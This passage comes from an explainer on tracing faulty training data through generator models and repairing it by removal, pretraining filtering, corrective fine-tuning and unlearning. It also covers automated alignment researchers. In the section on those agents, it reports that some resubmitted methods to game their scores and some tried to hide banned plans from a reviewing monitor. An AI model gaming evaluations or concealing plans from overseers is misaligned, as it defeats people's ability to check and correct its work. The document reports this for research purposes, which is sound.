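When a model writes the training data, even a perfect attribution method gives only part of the explanation for a model's behaviour. Suppose some online tutorials teach people to round every price to the nearest pound before adding. A generator model learns the habit and writes a task asking for the total cost, to the nearest pound, of three items at £2.40 each. It gives £6 as the reference answer, because 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The real total is £7.20, so the answer should be £7. A student model trained on this task and others like it starts to get customers' bills wrong.

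An auditor who runs attribution on the student would, with luck, find the task near the top of the list. The tutorials wouldn't appear anywhere on it. They were never in the student's training set, so they have no weight wᵢ to change. To go further, the auditor needs:

- the provenance record, to identify the exact generator, prompt and random seed
- the generator's weights, and preferably its checkpoints
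- the generator's own training data
- the record of whichever verifier accepted £6 as correct

The auditor can then ask which of the generator's training items made it more likely to write £6 than £7 in response to that prompt. This is ordinary attribution, applied to the generator instead of the student.

The two steps have to be combined over many tasks, because removing the tutorials would change how often the generator makes the mistake, not the wording of one task. Suppose the generator rounds too early in 300 of 1,000 pricing tasks, and would do so in only 100 without the tutorials. If each faulty task adds 0.05 percentage points to the student's error rate, the tutorials account for about

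200 × 0.05 = 10 percentage points

Both inputs are estimates, so their errors compound. The calculation also assumes that the effects of separate items can be added together. Quirke and colleagues say all the methods in their library make this assumption.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends attribution across successive stages of training. This works within one model because each stage starts from the weights of the previous one. A student model receives only text from its generator, so the auditor needs access to both models. If another company owns the generator and won't share it, the auditor can trace the student's behaviour back to the synthetic task but no further.

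The auditor may not need to trace the behaviour all the way back. They could first run the generator again with a plainer prompt. If it now answers £7, the developer can fix the prompt without knowing about the tutorials. If the trait passed through subliminal learning, attribution may not help much even on the student, since the effect could be spread thinly over thousands of tasks that all look fine.

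### Removing the data and training again

Once the developer knows which data caused a fault, there are four main ways to correct it:

| Method | What the developer does | Does it survive further training? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deletes the items and retrains from an earlier checkpoint | It should, if the search found every bad item | Repeating the training |
| Pretraining filter | Keeps a subject out from the start | Largely, for knowledge | A new pretraining run, if the model already exists |
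| Corrective fine-tuning | Trains on examples of the right behaviour | Uncertain | Small |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to lose or scramble what it knows | Poorly | Small |

How much retraining is needed to remove bad items depends on when they first entered training. Repeating a fine-tuning stage may take days, but if the items were spread through pretraining, the developer has to repeat almost all of the training. The search also has to be thorough. Removing the most influential fifth of the bad career advice discussed earlier helped only a little, because the rest was bad advice too.

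### Filtering before pretraining

A developer who knows in advance what a model shouldn't learn can keep it out of pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with knowledge related to biological weapons, using a harmless stand-in for the dangerous material:

```
have a large model list key terms from 24,453 papers on the subject
for each document in the training data:
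    if it contains fewer than two of the terms: keep it
    otherwise: have a small classifier read it
        remove it if the classifier's score is too high
```

The filter used less than 1% of the compute needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining set. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without multiple-choice options, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

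The effect also lasted when O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the removed subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. This much fine-tuning is still only a small obstacle to a well-funded attacker, but the attacker would also need good data on the subject, which the researchers suspect would be harder to get. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. Given a passage containing the answer, filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones.

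Removing whole documents is also fairly crude. GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages, as Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed individual tokens instead, to filter out medical knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about a thirtieth of the compute. The gap grew with model size, so filtering may work better still on much larger models if the trend continues. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) likewise found that bigger models needed more compute to recover the filtered ability, although the smallest ones recovered it almost immediately.

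Filters can also remove useful knowledge of related subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measured the damage as the share of training compute the model had in effect lost. Two filters aimed at biology caused losses of 95% and 96% on biology, as intended. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the loss was 7% with the weaker filter and 67% with the stricter one. An alternative method confines the unwanted knowledge to one part of the model during training and then deletes that part. It caused losses of 99% on biology and 38% on the related subjects, but also 5% on general knowledge.

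O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works much better for removing knowledge than for removing tendencies such as rudeness or obeying harmful requests, which don't depend on precise facts from a small set of documents. Other teams had found that models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. Adding good examples may change tendencies more than removing bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to filtered data. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time if the documents appeared throughout pretraining, and 9.8% if they appeared only in midtraining.

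### Corrective fine-tuning and unlearning

Most developers would rather not repeat pretraining to fix a fault, so they usually fine-tune the existing model. Fine-tuning seems to hide a behaviour more often than it removes it. It can work very well on the standard tests, but the misbehaviour may return when a prompt resembles the original bad data, as it did in the models trained on insecure code.

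Unlearning tries to remove unwanted knowledge from a trained model or make it unusable. In circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, the developer trains the model to keep its internal activity unchanged on harmless text and to make it as different as possible from the original on harmful text, so that the model can't use what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that this initially suppressed the unwanted knowledge about as well as filtering did. But when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, with nothing about weapons in it, the protection quickly disappeared, while filtered models didn't change. Rathi and Radford also found token filtering ten times as resistant as a leading unlearning method to fine-tuning intended to restore the knowledge.

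Circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous information in the prompt, which filtering couldn't do. The two methods therefore work better together, though none of the combinations held up when models were both fine-tuned and given such information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also tried deliberately teaching the models false biology, but this didn't help and often made the filtered models better at the questions, perhaps because they had at least learned the vocabulary.

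A fragile repair is less of a problem in a closed model, because outsiders can't fine-tune it. The developer's own later training could still undo the repair by accident, so someone needs to repeat the tests after every training stage.

### Automated researchers that repair models

Researchers normally need many rounds of trial and error to find a good corrective method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave that work to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each of the ten failures mentioned earlier, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and shared the result with the others. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see any of the test questions.

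The score for each test was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean over three to five tests, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on the third scored zero. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception, the agents averaged 85% over several runs, compared with 20% for six experienced researchers. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

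The repairs for all ten failures also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. This is good evidence that a model can help correct its successor, at least on these ten failures.

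The work was also unusually easy to audit. Before training, each agent described its method in a short paper that nobody could change afterwards, and a monitor rejected any code that didn't match the description. A separate check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a better score by chance, but some agents tried to hide a banned plan from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

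The main restriction is that someone has to be able to measure the failure. One measurement isn't enough, because the repair didn't generalise when the agents worked against a single test. A new or rare fault has no tests at all. Before anyone thought to count goblins, for example, an automated researcher would have had no measure to reduce. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when people can't easily judge the answer to a question, automated research may contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, which would leave a developer confident in a repair that had failed.

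### Whether automation makes correction easier

The case for automation is strongest when the fault is in the instructions or settings used to produce the data. If people wrote 10,000 tasks under bad instructions, the developer has to pay people to write them again, and those who misunderstood an instruction won't all correct their mistake at once. At one hour per task and Mercor's average rate of $86, the rewriting would cost $860,000. At $11.88 per usable task, the price for Kimi K3 in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, a model could replace them for about $119,000. The developer only has to correct the prompt or threshold and run the program again to apply the correction to every item.

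But regenerating one dataset doesn't repair the models that already learned from the old one. Suppose the generator that rounds too early produced three datasets, each used to train one model, and each of those models then produced three more datasets, again used to train one model each. After two generations, 12 datasets and 12 models may carry the fault. Correcting the generator won't fix those models, so each needs testing, and any that fail need retraining or at least corrective fine-tuning. Repairs should start with the oldest models, because a repaired model can relearn the fault from data produced by an unrepaired one.

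Banerjee and Aarne imagine an extreme case in which a company discovers that its coding agent has been compromised for nine months. Nobody can tell the safe code from the rest, so everything the agent wrote has to be discarded. Good provenance records would narrow the search to the affected items, though they wouldn't make the retraining cheaper. Little is known about how well developers could manage such a repair in practice. Pu and colleagues cite another survey's finding that there is little evidence of successful repair across successive systems.

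A faulty curator model makes matters worse, because it can restore what the developer removed. Take the earlier example of a curator that slightly favours long answers, multiplying their odds by 1.5 each round. If the developer cleans the data until only 10% of the answers are long, the share after six more rounds is

1.5⁶ ÷ (1.5⁶ + 9) ≈ 56%

so a thorough clean-up would be undone without anyone making a new mistake. The developer has to repair the curator before cleaning the data.

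The judge that checks the repair must not have the same fault. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) make this a general condition for testing self-improving systems: the model that grades the final result must not share the systematic errors of the model that guided the work. Their review of 90 studies suggests that even simpler precautions are often missing, as only 60% reported results on tasks not used for selection. For a known fault, the developer can also plant faulty items in a batch, as an auditor would when testing for blind spots, and check whether they make up a larger share of what the repaired curator selects than of the batch.
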